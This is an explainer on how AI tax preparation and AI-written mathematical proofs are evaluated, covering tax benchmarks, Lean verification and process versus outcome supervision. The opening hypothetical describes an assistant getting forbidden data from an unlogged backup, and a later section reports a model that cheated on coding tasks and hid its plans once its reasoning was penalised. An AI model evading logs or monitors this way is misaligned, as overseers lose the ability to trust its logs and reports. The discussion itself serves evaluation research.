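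Suppose the assistant's developer penalises it whenever the log shows that it opened a forbidden folder, and a year later the log shows none. The assistant may now follow the instruction, or it may get the same information from a backup copy that the log doesn't cover. Either way, the taxpayer would receive the same correct form and the same clean log.

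## How well does AI prepare tax returns, and is checking the return enough?

About 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 tax returns, up from 11% a year earlier, according to Adobe polling reported by CBS News (2026). Few of them had a correct return to compare the result with. To measure how often AI gets returns right, researchers invent taxpayers and have experts work out what each one owes.

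### TaxCalcBench

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the returns of 51 invented taxpayers. The researchers work at Column Tax, which builds tax-calculation software and so benefits if models turn out to need it.

Filing a return involves collecting documents, entering the information and calculating the tax. TaxCalcBench tests only the calculation. The model receives every fact it needs, already sorted and labelled, such as wages of $50,000 from box 1 of a wage slip. It must fill in Form 1040, the main federal form, line by line. The returns are fairly simple. They cover wages, self-employment, investments and common credits, and involve no state income tax.

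Under strict scoring, a return is correct only if every line the evaluators compare matches the answer key. They compare the lines that most affect the tax. Lenient scoring allows a difference of up to $5 on each line. The best of the four models got 81% of lines right but only 32% of returns, because one early mistake can make every line that depends on it wrong.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, ran newer models on returns for the 2025 tax year:

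| Model | Tax year | Returns right, strict | Returns right, lenient | Lines right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2024 | 27% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2024 | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2025 | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2025 | 64% | 76% | 89% |
| GPT-6 | 2025 | 38% | 54% | 83% |
| GPT-6 with web search | 2025 | 66% | 78% | 89% |

The rise from 32% to 40% probably understates how much the models have improved, because the newer test includes state returns and Congress changed many tax rules for 2025. GPT-6 did far better with web search, which suggests it had lacked some of the information it needed, although it may also have found calculators or worked examples online.

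A model can also get a return right once and wrong the next time. Bock and colleagues ran each return four times and found that scores fell when they required more of the runs to be correct. *TaxBench*, a benchmark from the tax company Rivet, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 73.3% on tax calculations in a single attempt and 21.1% when all five attempts had to succeed. Rivet seems to have calculated the five-attempt scores by assuming that each attempt fails independently, because 21.1% is almost exactly 73.3% raised to the fifth power and the other five-attempt scores follow the same rule. Models often fail the same task repeatedly, so the true figure is probably higher.

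### Tests with documents and questions

In March 2026 the New York Times published a test of Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The test, which also appeared in The Star as *A word to the wise* (2026), used eight fictional cases that the filing service TaxSlayer had written to train people. On average, the chatbots got the refund or the amount owed wrong by more than $2,000. They still made mistakes when they had all the necessary forms, but did better when the reporters used the most advanced models and sorted every piece of information by the tax document it belonged to.

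An average error doesn't show how many returns were right. Eight returns that are each wrong by $2,000 have the same average error as seven perfect returns and one that is wrong by $16,000. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI.

DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a test designed by Columbia University researchers, is closer to an accountant's job. It has 55 invented cases for the 2025 tax year. The AI agent gets some of the facts, a collection of official guidance, an empty workbook and 30 minutes. It must get the remaining facts from a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked, so the agent has to notice what is missing.

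Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result in 81.8% of cases, the best score of the nine models. But no model got all the key fields right in more than 64.0% of cases. So at least 17.8% of Fable 5.1's returns had the right result but a mistake in a key field. Someone who checked only the result would have approved these returns, which made up more than a fifth of those with the right result. The paper is still under review and the cases aren't public yet, so outsiders can't check these figures.

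### Which mistakes change the total?

One common mistake in TaxCalcBench is calculating the tax from the tax rates when the instructions for Form 1040 say to look it up in a table, as they do for taxable incomes below $100,000. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 correctly added 10% of the first $16,550 to 12% of the remaining $9,450 and got $2,789. The table gives $2,792 for every income from $26,000 up to $26,050, because that is the tax on $26,025, the middle of the range.

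An exact check of the total would catch this mistake, but one that allowed a $5 difference would not. Bock and colleagues attribute much of the gap between strict and lenient scores to this mistake. The rates give the right answer at exactly $26,025, so a tester who happened to choose that income would miss the problem, just as one who tried no low incomes would miss the error in the invented formula that failed only for low earners.

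Other errors come from wrong figures. When calculating a health-insurance credit, Gemini 2.5 Flash used a poverty line of $15,060 instead of $14,580 and put amounts on the wrong lines. Checking the total will expose an error like this if it changes the tax and no other error cancels it.

Models also misjudged who was eligible for credits, including the Child Tax Credit. Wrongly allowing a credit usually changes the total enough for anyone with the right answer to notice. But some credits cannot reduce a tax bill below zero. If the taxpayer already owes nothing, allowing such a credit by mistake leaves the total unchanged, but the same mistake may cost money the following year.

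A total can be right when two figures behind it are wrong. In one case, a taxpayer had earned $1,222 in interest and paid a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early. The full interest belongs under income on Form 1040, and the penalty belongs among the deductions on a separate schedule. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the penalty from the interest and reported $10 of interest. If a preparer does this and doesn't deduct the penalty again, the taxpayer's income after deductions is still right, and usually so is the tax. But the bank reports the $1,222 to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, which compares such reports with people's returns. The taxpayer may have to explain the missing $1,212 even if she paid the right tax.

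Checking a return against an answer key won't catch a false fact if the key relies on the same fact. If a client says he worked from home all year when he didn't, the model and the expert can both do the calculations correctly and still get the wrong tax. In practice there may be no key, since Bock and colleagues note that even the IRS has no tax-calculation software of its own that could supply one. Without a key, someone has to redo the return or check the steps.

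### Is it fair to test the model alone?

According to the New York Times article, chatbots made the errors because they predict the next word and don't truly understand how the pieces of information are connected. Marcus (2026), in *Don’t trust Generative AI to do your taxes*, said he had been arguing this for years.

There is some evidence for this view. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in figures that depend on long chains of calculations, and some figures in their returns took 30 steps to calculate. A model that got each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 30 steps without a mistake only about 74% of the time.

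But a model can write a program to do the calculations. According to micro1, a company that ran its own tax benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a script to compute the whole return, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often relied on internal reasoning and struggled with complicated returns.

Han and colleagues took this approach much further. They gave models the tax forms and official instructions and had them write a small function for each line that needed calculating. They ran the resulting programs on worked examples, told the models which lines were wrong and had them correct those functions. Finally, they tested the programs on TaxCalcBench returns that they had not used for the corrections. GPT-6's program got 95% of the 2025 returns right before any corrections and 100% afterwards.

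The comparison with the 66% that GPT-6 scored on its own is inexact. The paper reports a test of 51 returns, but the percentages fit 50 returns for the models working alone and 40 for the programs. The gap is still too large for those 10 returns to explain. A system that predicts words wrote a program that calculated the tax correctly, so the way chatbots work doesn't stop them from being useful for taxes. It is a better reason to avoid having one calculate a whole return without a program.

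Accrual, a company that sells AI to accountants, makes a similar argument in Accounting Today's *"AI can't do accounting" benchmarks are asking the wrong question*. It says a fair test would pair the model with a tax engine, conventional software that applies the tax rules exactly. The model would read the documents and fill in worksheets, and the engine would do the calculations. This should prevent the mistake with the tax table and most arithmetic errors.

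Accrual also argues that benchmarks leave out much of what accountants use. About a quarter of the files needed for a return are emails, client notes, last year's papers and similar material. Accountants review drafts before filing them, so it helps if the AI flags a doubt, such as whether a daughter over 19 still counts as a dependent. A benchmark that accepts only a number would count that question as a failure.

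These objections to TaxCalcBench are reasonable, but they apply less to TaxLab, where the agent can ask questions and consult guidance. Even there, the best model made a mistake in a key field in 36% of cases. Accrual says its system drafted tens of thousands of returns in the 2026 season but gives no error rate. Its views on checking totals are more useful because they come from comparing drafts with the returns firms filed. It found that a draft with an obvious omission could look fine when judged by dollar amounts, so it now counts the steps an accountant needs to turn the draft into the filed return.

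Column Tax and Accrual agree that a model needs a tax engine, and both have products to sell. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, also has products to sell. It told Money (2026) that it had tested leading models and found them too unreliable for preparing taxes.

The best independent evidence for pairing comes from *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). The study used 100 invented cases from a dataset that OpenAI also drew on when it launched GPT-4. The dataset's creators based the cases on nine sections of US tax law, which they edited moderately to make each section self-contained and unambiguous.

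| How GPT-5 worked | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Translated the rules and the facts into a program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Translated only the facts, using rules that people had coded | 86 | 9 | 5 |

In the third row, GPT-5 also saw five similar cases that people had already translated. The division of labour greatly reduced wrong answers, but much of the improvement depended on people having coded the rules correctly. Nine answers were still wrong, probably because the model had misread some of the facts. A tax engine doesn't correct such errors, so if a receipt is misread, it calculates an exact tax from the wrong information.

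Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what a company would have to charge to break even if it paid for its mistakes. They counted overpaid tax in full, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 whenever the system gave no answer. The break-even price fell from about $299 per return when GPT-5 worked alone to about $16 with the coded rules. However, the formula leaves out smaller underpayments, so a return that understated the tax by $4,000 would add nothing to the price, although the taxpayer would still owe the money.

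The program also makes the work easier to check because its steps produce the answer, which may not be true of a model's written reasoning. A reviewer can trace each figure back to a rule and a fact, then compare the fact with the documents.

That is worth doing even when the test scores are excellent. Han and colleagues compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference version. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Opus was wrong in six of those cases, and the reference version was wrong in the other. One of the incorrect Opus functions, for Virginia, left a colon out of a label and so never counted a spouse as 65 or older, though it could have handled any number of younger couples correctly.

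Their 51 test returns for 2024 tested only about 73% of the program's branches, the points at which it chooses between rules, so even a perfect score leaves many of them untested. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a related problem, in which three discrepancies between machine-written tax rules and a standard tax calculator appeared only when researchers compared several tax years.

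### What the law requires besides the right total

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, warns in *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) that AI may not answer complicated tax questions accurately. Even a taxpayer with an accurate return has other legal duties.

Section 6065 of the Internal Revenue Code, the main US tax statute, generally requires tax returns to include a declaration made under penalties of perjury. On Form 1040, taxpayers declare that they have examined the return and its schedules and that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, they are true, correct and complete. The declaration covers individual entries, such as interest, as well as the total. Taxpayers therefore can't honestly sign it without looking at the return, however good the software is.

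Section 6001 requires taxpayers to keep the records that the IRS prescribes. These must support the income and deductions on the return, so a correct figure without supporting records can still cause trouble. The law also allows a 20% penalty on underpayments that result from negligence or disregard of the rules. Jurayj and colleagues note that using AI for a tax return at all might be considered negligent, although they assume it isn't.

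Paid preparers must also be diligent in checking whether clients qualify for certain credits or for head-of-household status, and section 6695(g) penalises those who aren't. IRS regulations require them to complete a checklist, ask more questions if the information seems wrong or incomplete, write down the questions and answers at the time, and keep the records for three years. The penalty is for failing to do this, so a preparer who skips the questions can face it even if the client turns out to qualify. Output-based evaluation of the return therefore can't show whether the preparer met these requirements.

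### Two returns with the same mileage

Suppose a self-employed piano tuner drove 8,000 miles for work in 2025. At the standard rate of 70 cents a mile, she can deduct $5,600. If she kept a log of the date, distance, destination and purpose of each trip, one AI system might add up the miles from it. If she kept no log, another might enter 8,000 miles because that seems typical for a piano tuner, and happen to be right. The two returns would be identical.

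If the IRS audits the return, she can defend the deduction with a log but will probably lose it without one. Courts sometimes accept a reasonable estimate of a business expense, but for cars and travel, section 274(d) requires adequate records or other evidence that backs up the taxpayer's own account. If her combined tax rate is 30%, losing the deduction would cost her $1,680, and a 20% negligence penalty would add $336.

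An examiner who had the correct total would approve both returns. She would have to ask where the 8,000 came from to tell them apart, but she wouldn't need to know how either system works internally, or whether it added up the trips as a person would. If the piano tuner had kept a log that the second system never saw, she could use it to defend the guessed figure too. The system's method would still be bad, and the tuner would have good reason not to use that system next year.

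None of these legal duties requires software to work the way a person does. A program can follow even the tax table rule without looking anything up, because applying the tax rates to the middle of each range gives the table's figures. The law does require people to take responsibility, since the taxpayer has to sign the return and a paid preparer has to answer for the checks. The regulations also set a human standard for those checks, based on whether a reasonable, well-informed preparer would have thought the client's information looked wrong. A machine can meet that standard if it finds the same problems by any method, and someone follows them up and records the answers.

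## What should an evaluation check, and when is the output enough?

There is rarely a known correct answer to check a tax return against. In mathematics, though, a computer can sometimes check finished work completely, and then nobody needs to ask how its author produced it.

### Proofs that software can check

Suppose a model claims that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². A tester can confirm that 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, which is 3². Even if she tried a million values of *n* without finding an exception, there might still be one. A proof rules out exceptions in two steps. First, the claim is true for *n* = 1. Second, if it is true for some *n*, adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)², so it is also true for *n* + 1.

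To check a proof in Lean, someone writes the statement and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the kernel and agrees that the formal statement is the right one doesn't need to know whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a lucky guess. This is output-based evaluation even though the kernel checks every step, because the proof is the output and the kernel doesn't check the search that led to it.

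On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the rest might contain errors, and the first were found within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more.

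Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell, who thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

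A verified proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true, but much weaker evidence that the model is reliable. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model fails, or how much to trust its next proof if nobody has formalised it.

### What a Lean check leaves open

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. For example, a proof could show that a tax program follows last year's law when it should follow this year's. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that shows each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the matching phrase in the paper, so that the author can compare them without reading the Lean proof. When its developers ran the tool on one of their own papers, it proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired,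 though neither was a main result.

A Lean proof can also depend on results that nobody has formalised. AI agents found the proofs in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), which lists what Lean has checked. Lean confirms the paper's own steps but assumes certain results from other papers. If one of those results were false, Lean would still accept every step that used it.

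The formal proof may also differ from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a user who gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². Lean accepted the result, which would have misled anyone who took this as a check of the written proof.

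Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves something weaker. They make no claim about whether the paper is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean code is enough for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to reuse the paper's stronger estimate.

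Lean doesn't check originality either. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### When people can rely on outputs

Passing a check is enough to accept a piece of work if the check covers every case that matters and applies the right standard. The tests in SWE-bench Verified met neither condition. They passed code that maintainers would reject and failed some fixes that worked. Some everyday tasks have a check that meets both. If a model claims to have divided 40 receipts into two piles with equal totals, anyone can add up the piles.

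When there is no complete check, an error rate measured in testing may be enough if mistakes are cheap to reverse. Suppose a preparer gets 1% of tax returns wrong and each mistake costs $50 to fix. The expected loss is 50 cents per return, so a $5 check of each return isn't worth buying. If each mistake costs $2,000, the expected loss is $20, and the same check pays for itself if it prevents more than a quarter of the mistakes. However, a mistake is cheap to reverse only if somebody notices it in time, and some mistakes, such as leaking a bank statement, can't be reversed at all.

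The error rate also has to come from a test that resembles the actual use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks do this poorly, because most score isolated questions and answers and ignore what people do with the answers. Taxpayers upload blurred photographs, change their minds and approve drafts they haven't read. The paper recommends adding field testing, which studies ordinary use, and red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. A tax firm could run a field test for one filing season, with an accountant checking every return before it goes out. That would be slow and expensive, and the developer might replace the model before the results came in.

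Since nobody can test every case, Burden prefers to estimate a system's underlying capabilities. The percentage of mazes a system solves depends on how many hard ones the tester included, but the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve does not. For a tax preparer, the equivalent might be the longest chain of calculations it can complete. An evaluator could use that length to predict how the system would do on returns outside the test, if she is right about what makes a return difficult.

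### What to add, and what it costs

When outputs aren't enough, evaluators can add several kinds of evidence:

| Addition | What it might reveal in a tax test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control experiment | The model is copying last year's return | Thinking of other explanations, then running the test again |
| Altered items | A rule works only for some incomes | A new answer key whenever the change affects the tax |
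| Repeated runs | The same return is right once and wrong the next time | Five runs cost five times as much as one |
| Error analysis | Several mistakes have the same cause | An expert's time for each wrong return |
| Review of steps | The total is right but an entry is wrong | Complete records, and an expert's time for each return |
| Internal inspection | The model ignores a fact it claims to use | Access to the weights, and hours of specialist work per prompt |

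In a 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, Mitchell proposed six principles for choosing among such methods. She took them from research on babies and animals, and sets them out in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. To see how they would apply, suppose a firm gives a model 100 invented tax returns and the model gets 88 right.

Mitchell starts with the testers' own biases. What looks like a happy smile on a monkey's face signifies terror, and a robot's smile is a programmed movement. Likewise, a courteous covering note doesn't show that a model was careful with the figures. The firm can have someone score the returns before anyone reads the notes, which costs almost nothing.

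Her second principle, which she thinks is perhaps the most important, is to look for other explanations of a success and control for them, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. If the test folders include last year's returns, the firm should run the test again without them, which takes little work once somebody has thought of it.

The third is to vary the test items. The firm can keep its answer key if it only shuffles the receipts, but if it changes a spouse's age, an accountant may have to recalculate the tax. Mitchell also complains that researchers rarely check whether a model gives the same answer when they repeat a question. Suppose the firm runs each return four more times, and only 70 of the 88 are right every time. Then the firm can't rely on the model for the other 18, even though its answers for them were right in the first test.

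Mitchell's fourth principle is to be curious about mechanisms. Many young children can count before they understand that numbers stand for quantities. Psychologists have learned a lot about this from behavioural experiments, even though they know little about the brain mechanisms. A firm without access to a model's weights can also experiment, for instance by changing a fact behind the home-office deduction and running the return again.

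The fifth is to distinguish performance from competence. The psychologist Jean Piaget believed that babies younger than about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't look for a toy under a cloth. Later researchers argued that babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. Similarly, the model may have gotten the 12 returns wrong because it couldn't read the photographs of the receipts. If it gets ten of them right when someone types out the receipts, the firm should fix the photographs before worrying about the model's knowledge of tax law.

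The last principle is to analyse failures and publish negative results. Mitchell cites a study that found GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was less likely text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. The firm could check whether the wrong returns tend to have unusual answers, such as a tax bill of zero. An accountant might need a day to go through 12 failures, but she would then know much better what to test next.

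Mitchell's principles are meant for finding out what a system can do, which isn't enough for a firm deciding whether to use it. They don't establish how many errors the firm can tolerate, and they don't cover harm the system does while it works, which only a log would show.

### Training on steps and training on answers

Most of the additions can be at least partly automated, but reviewing steps has usually required a lot of human work. Developers have tested whether that work improves models. In outcome supervision, a model or grader learns only from whether final answers are right, while in process supervision it learns from feedback on individual steps.

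In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of training a model to solve school arithmetic problems. One model learned by imitating people's step-by-step solutions, and another received a reward whenever its final answer was right. The first got roughly 22% of answers wrong and the second 23%. But when the answers were right, the reasoning contained a mistake about 11% of the time for the first model and 20% for the second.

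The team then trained separate graders to choose the best of many attempted solutions. Their best system reduced wrong answers to 12.7% and faulty reasoning among right answers to 3.4%. Graders trained only on final answers were almost as good at avoiding faulty reasoning as those trained on people's judgments of each step. In simple arithmetic, recognising a good step may be easier than working out whether the final answer is right, but that may not be true in other subjects.

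OpenAI's Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A grader trained on those labels then chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Its choice had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. The figure was 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer.

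The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison isn't exact, but process supervision also did better in smaller experiments with matched data. One likely reason is that training on final answers counts a solution as good even if faulty reasoning happened to reach the right answer. The study also measured success by final answers, so it shows that feedback on steps helped to find right answers, but not how often the reasoning in the chosen solutions was sound.

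Outcome supervision later proved far more powerful than these studies suggested. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding right answers and a simple output format, without grading steps. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried grading steps, but they were hard to define and to judge reliably, and the model could learn to exploit the grader. Other developers have since made heavy use of rewards for answers that software can check.

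This success shows that a model can become very capable without anyone grading its steps. The steps may still be unsound, because a careful derivation and a lucky guess earn the same reward. The reasoning models that wrote poor Olympiad proofs in 2025 were already good at contests that ask only for a final answer. DeepSeek returned to the problem later that year in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noting that right answers don't guarantee right reasoning. It trained one model to grade proofs and used the grades to reward another for writing them.

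The choice between judging results and judging reasoning is easier when Lean can check a model's proof. A developer can look only at the result and reward the model whenever Lean accepts the proof, and an unsound argument won't earn the reward. Most work, including most tax work, has no equivalent check.

### Objections to grading steps

A model can produce steps that don't reflect how it reached its answer, and the problem gets worse if developers train it to produce steps that graders like. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and openly planned to do so in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised it for those thoughts, it learned to leave them out and often went on cheating. This is a strong objection to rewarding a model's written reasoning. It is a weaker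 objection to checking logged actions, though a model may learn to avoid the log as well.

Graders may also favour work that looks as if a competent person wrote it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one of OpenAI's manuscripts so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and told reporters he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Bad writing doesn't show that a theorem is false, though it is reasonable for busy people to use it to decide what to read, and a proof that experts can't follow is much less useful to them.

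Graders can also approve steps that are wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts that OpenAI first considered one attempt likely to be correct, then changed its assessment after criticism from experts and others.

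AI graders have the same problem. Several AI systems independently reviewed the arguments in *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) and missed gaps in two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the same kind of system, found the gaps on the second day of an eight-day effort to formalise the paper in Lean, and repaired them. The earlier reviewers had worked from ordinary prose, while Lean's strict checker does not accept a proof that skips a step.

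Grading can also penalise a sound method because it is unfamiliar. Bastounis and colleagues give an example about square tables of numbers that are symmetric, so the entry in row 1, column 2 equals the one in row 2, column 1, and so on. The task is to prove that the trace of the table's square is never negative. A textbook-style proof first changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal becomes zero. ChatGPT's proof skipped this step and showed directly that the trace is a sum of squares. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *d*), it is *a*² + 2*b*² + *d*². A grader looking for the change of coordinates would mark down a shorter proof that is just as good.

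DeepSeek found a small drawback of this kind in training. R1-Zero's reasoning often mixed languages, so the company rewarded the final R1 model for sticking to one. This made the reasoning easier for people to read but slightly lowered performance. Graders can avoid some of these drawbacks by checking whether each step is valid instead of comparing it to a reference solution, but this takes more expertise and usually more time.

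The most practical objection to checking steps is that it takes time that could be used to test more cases. OpenAI says it has a 1,147-page proof related to a famous problem in Yang–Mills theory, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Formal checking can be much faster. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

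A tax firm faces a similar tradeoff. Suppose it can pay an accountant for 100 hours, and she needs 15 minutes to compare a return's total with an answer key or two hours to go through its steps. She can then check the totals of 400 returns or the steps of 50. If the model mishandles a kind of income that one client in 100 has, 400 random returns will include at least one such client about 98% of the time, but 50 will include one only about 40% of the time. However, going through the steps might reveal an invented mileage figure behind a correct total, which comparing totals would not. If she spent 80 hours on totals, she would still have a 96% chance of including a client with the unusual income, and she could use the other 20 hours to go through ten returns whose totals were right but whose deductions depended on records the model should have asked for.
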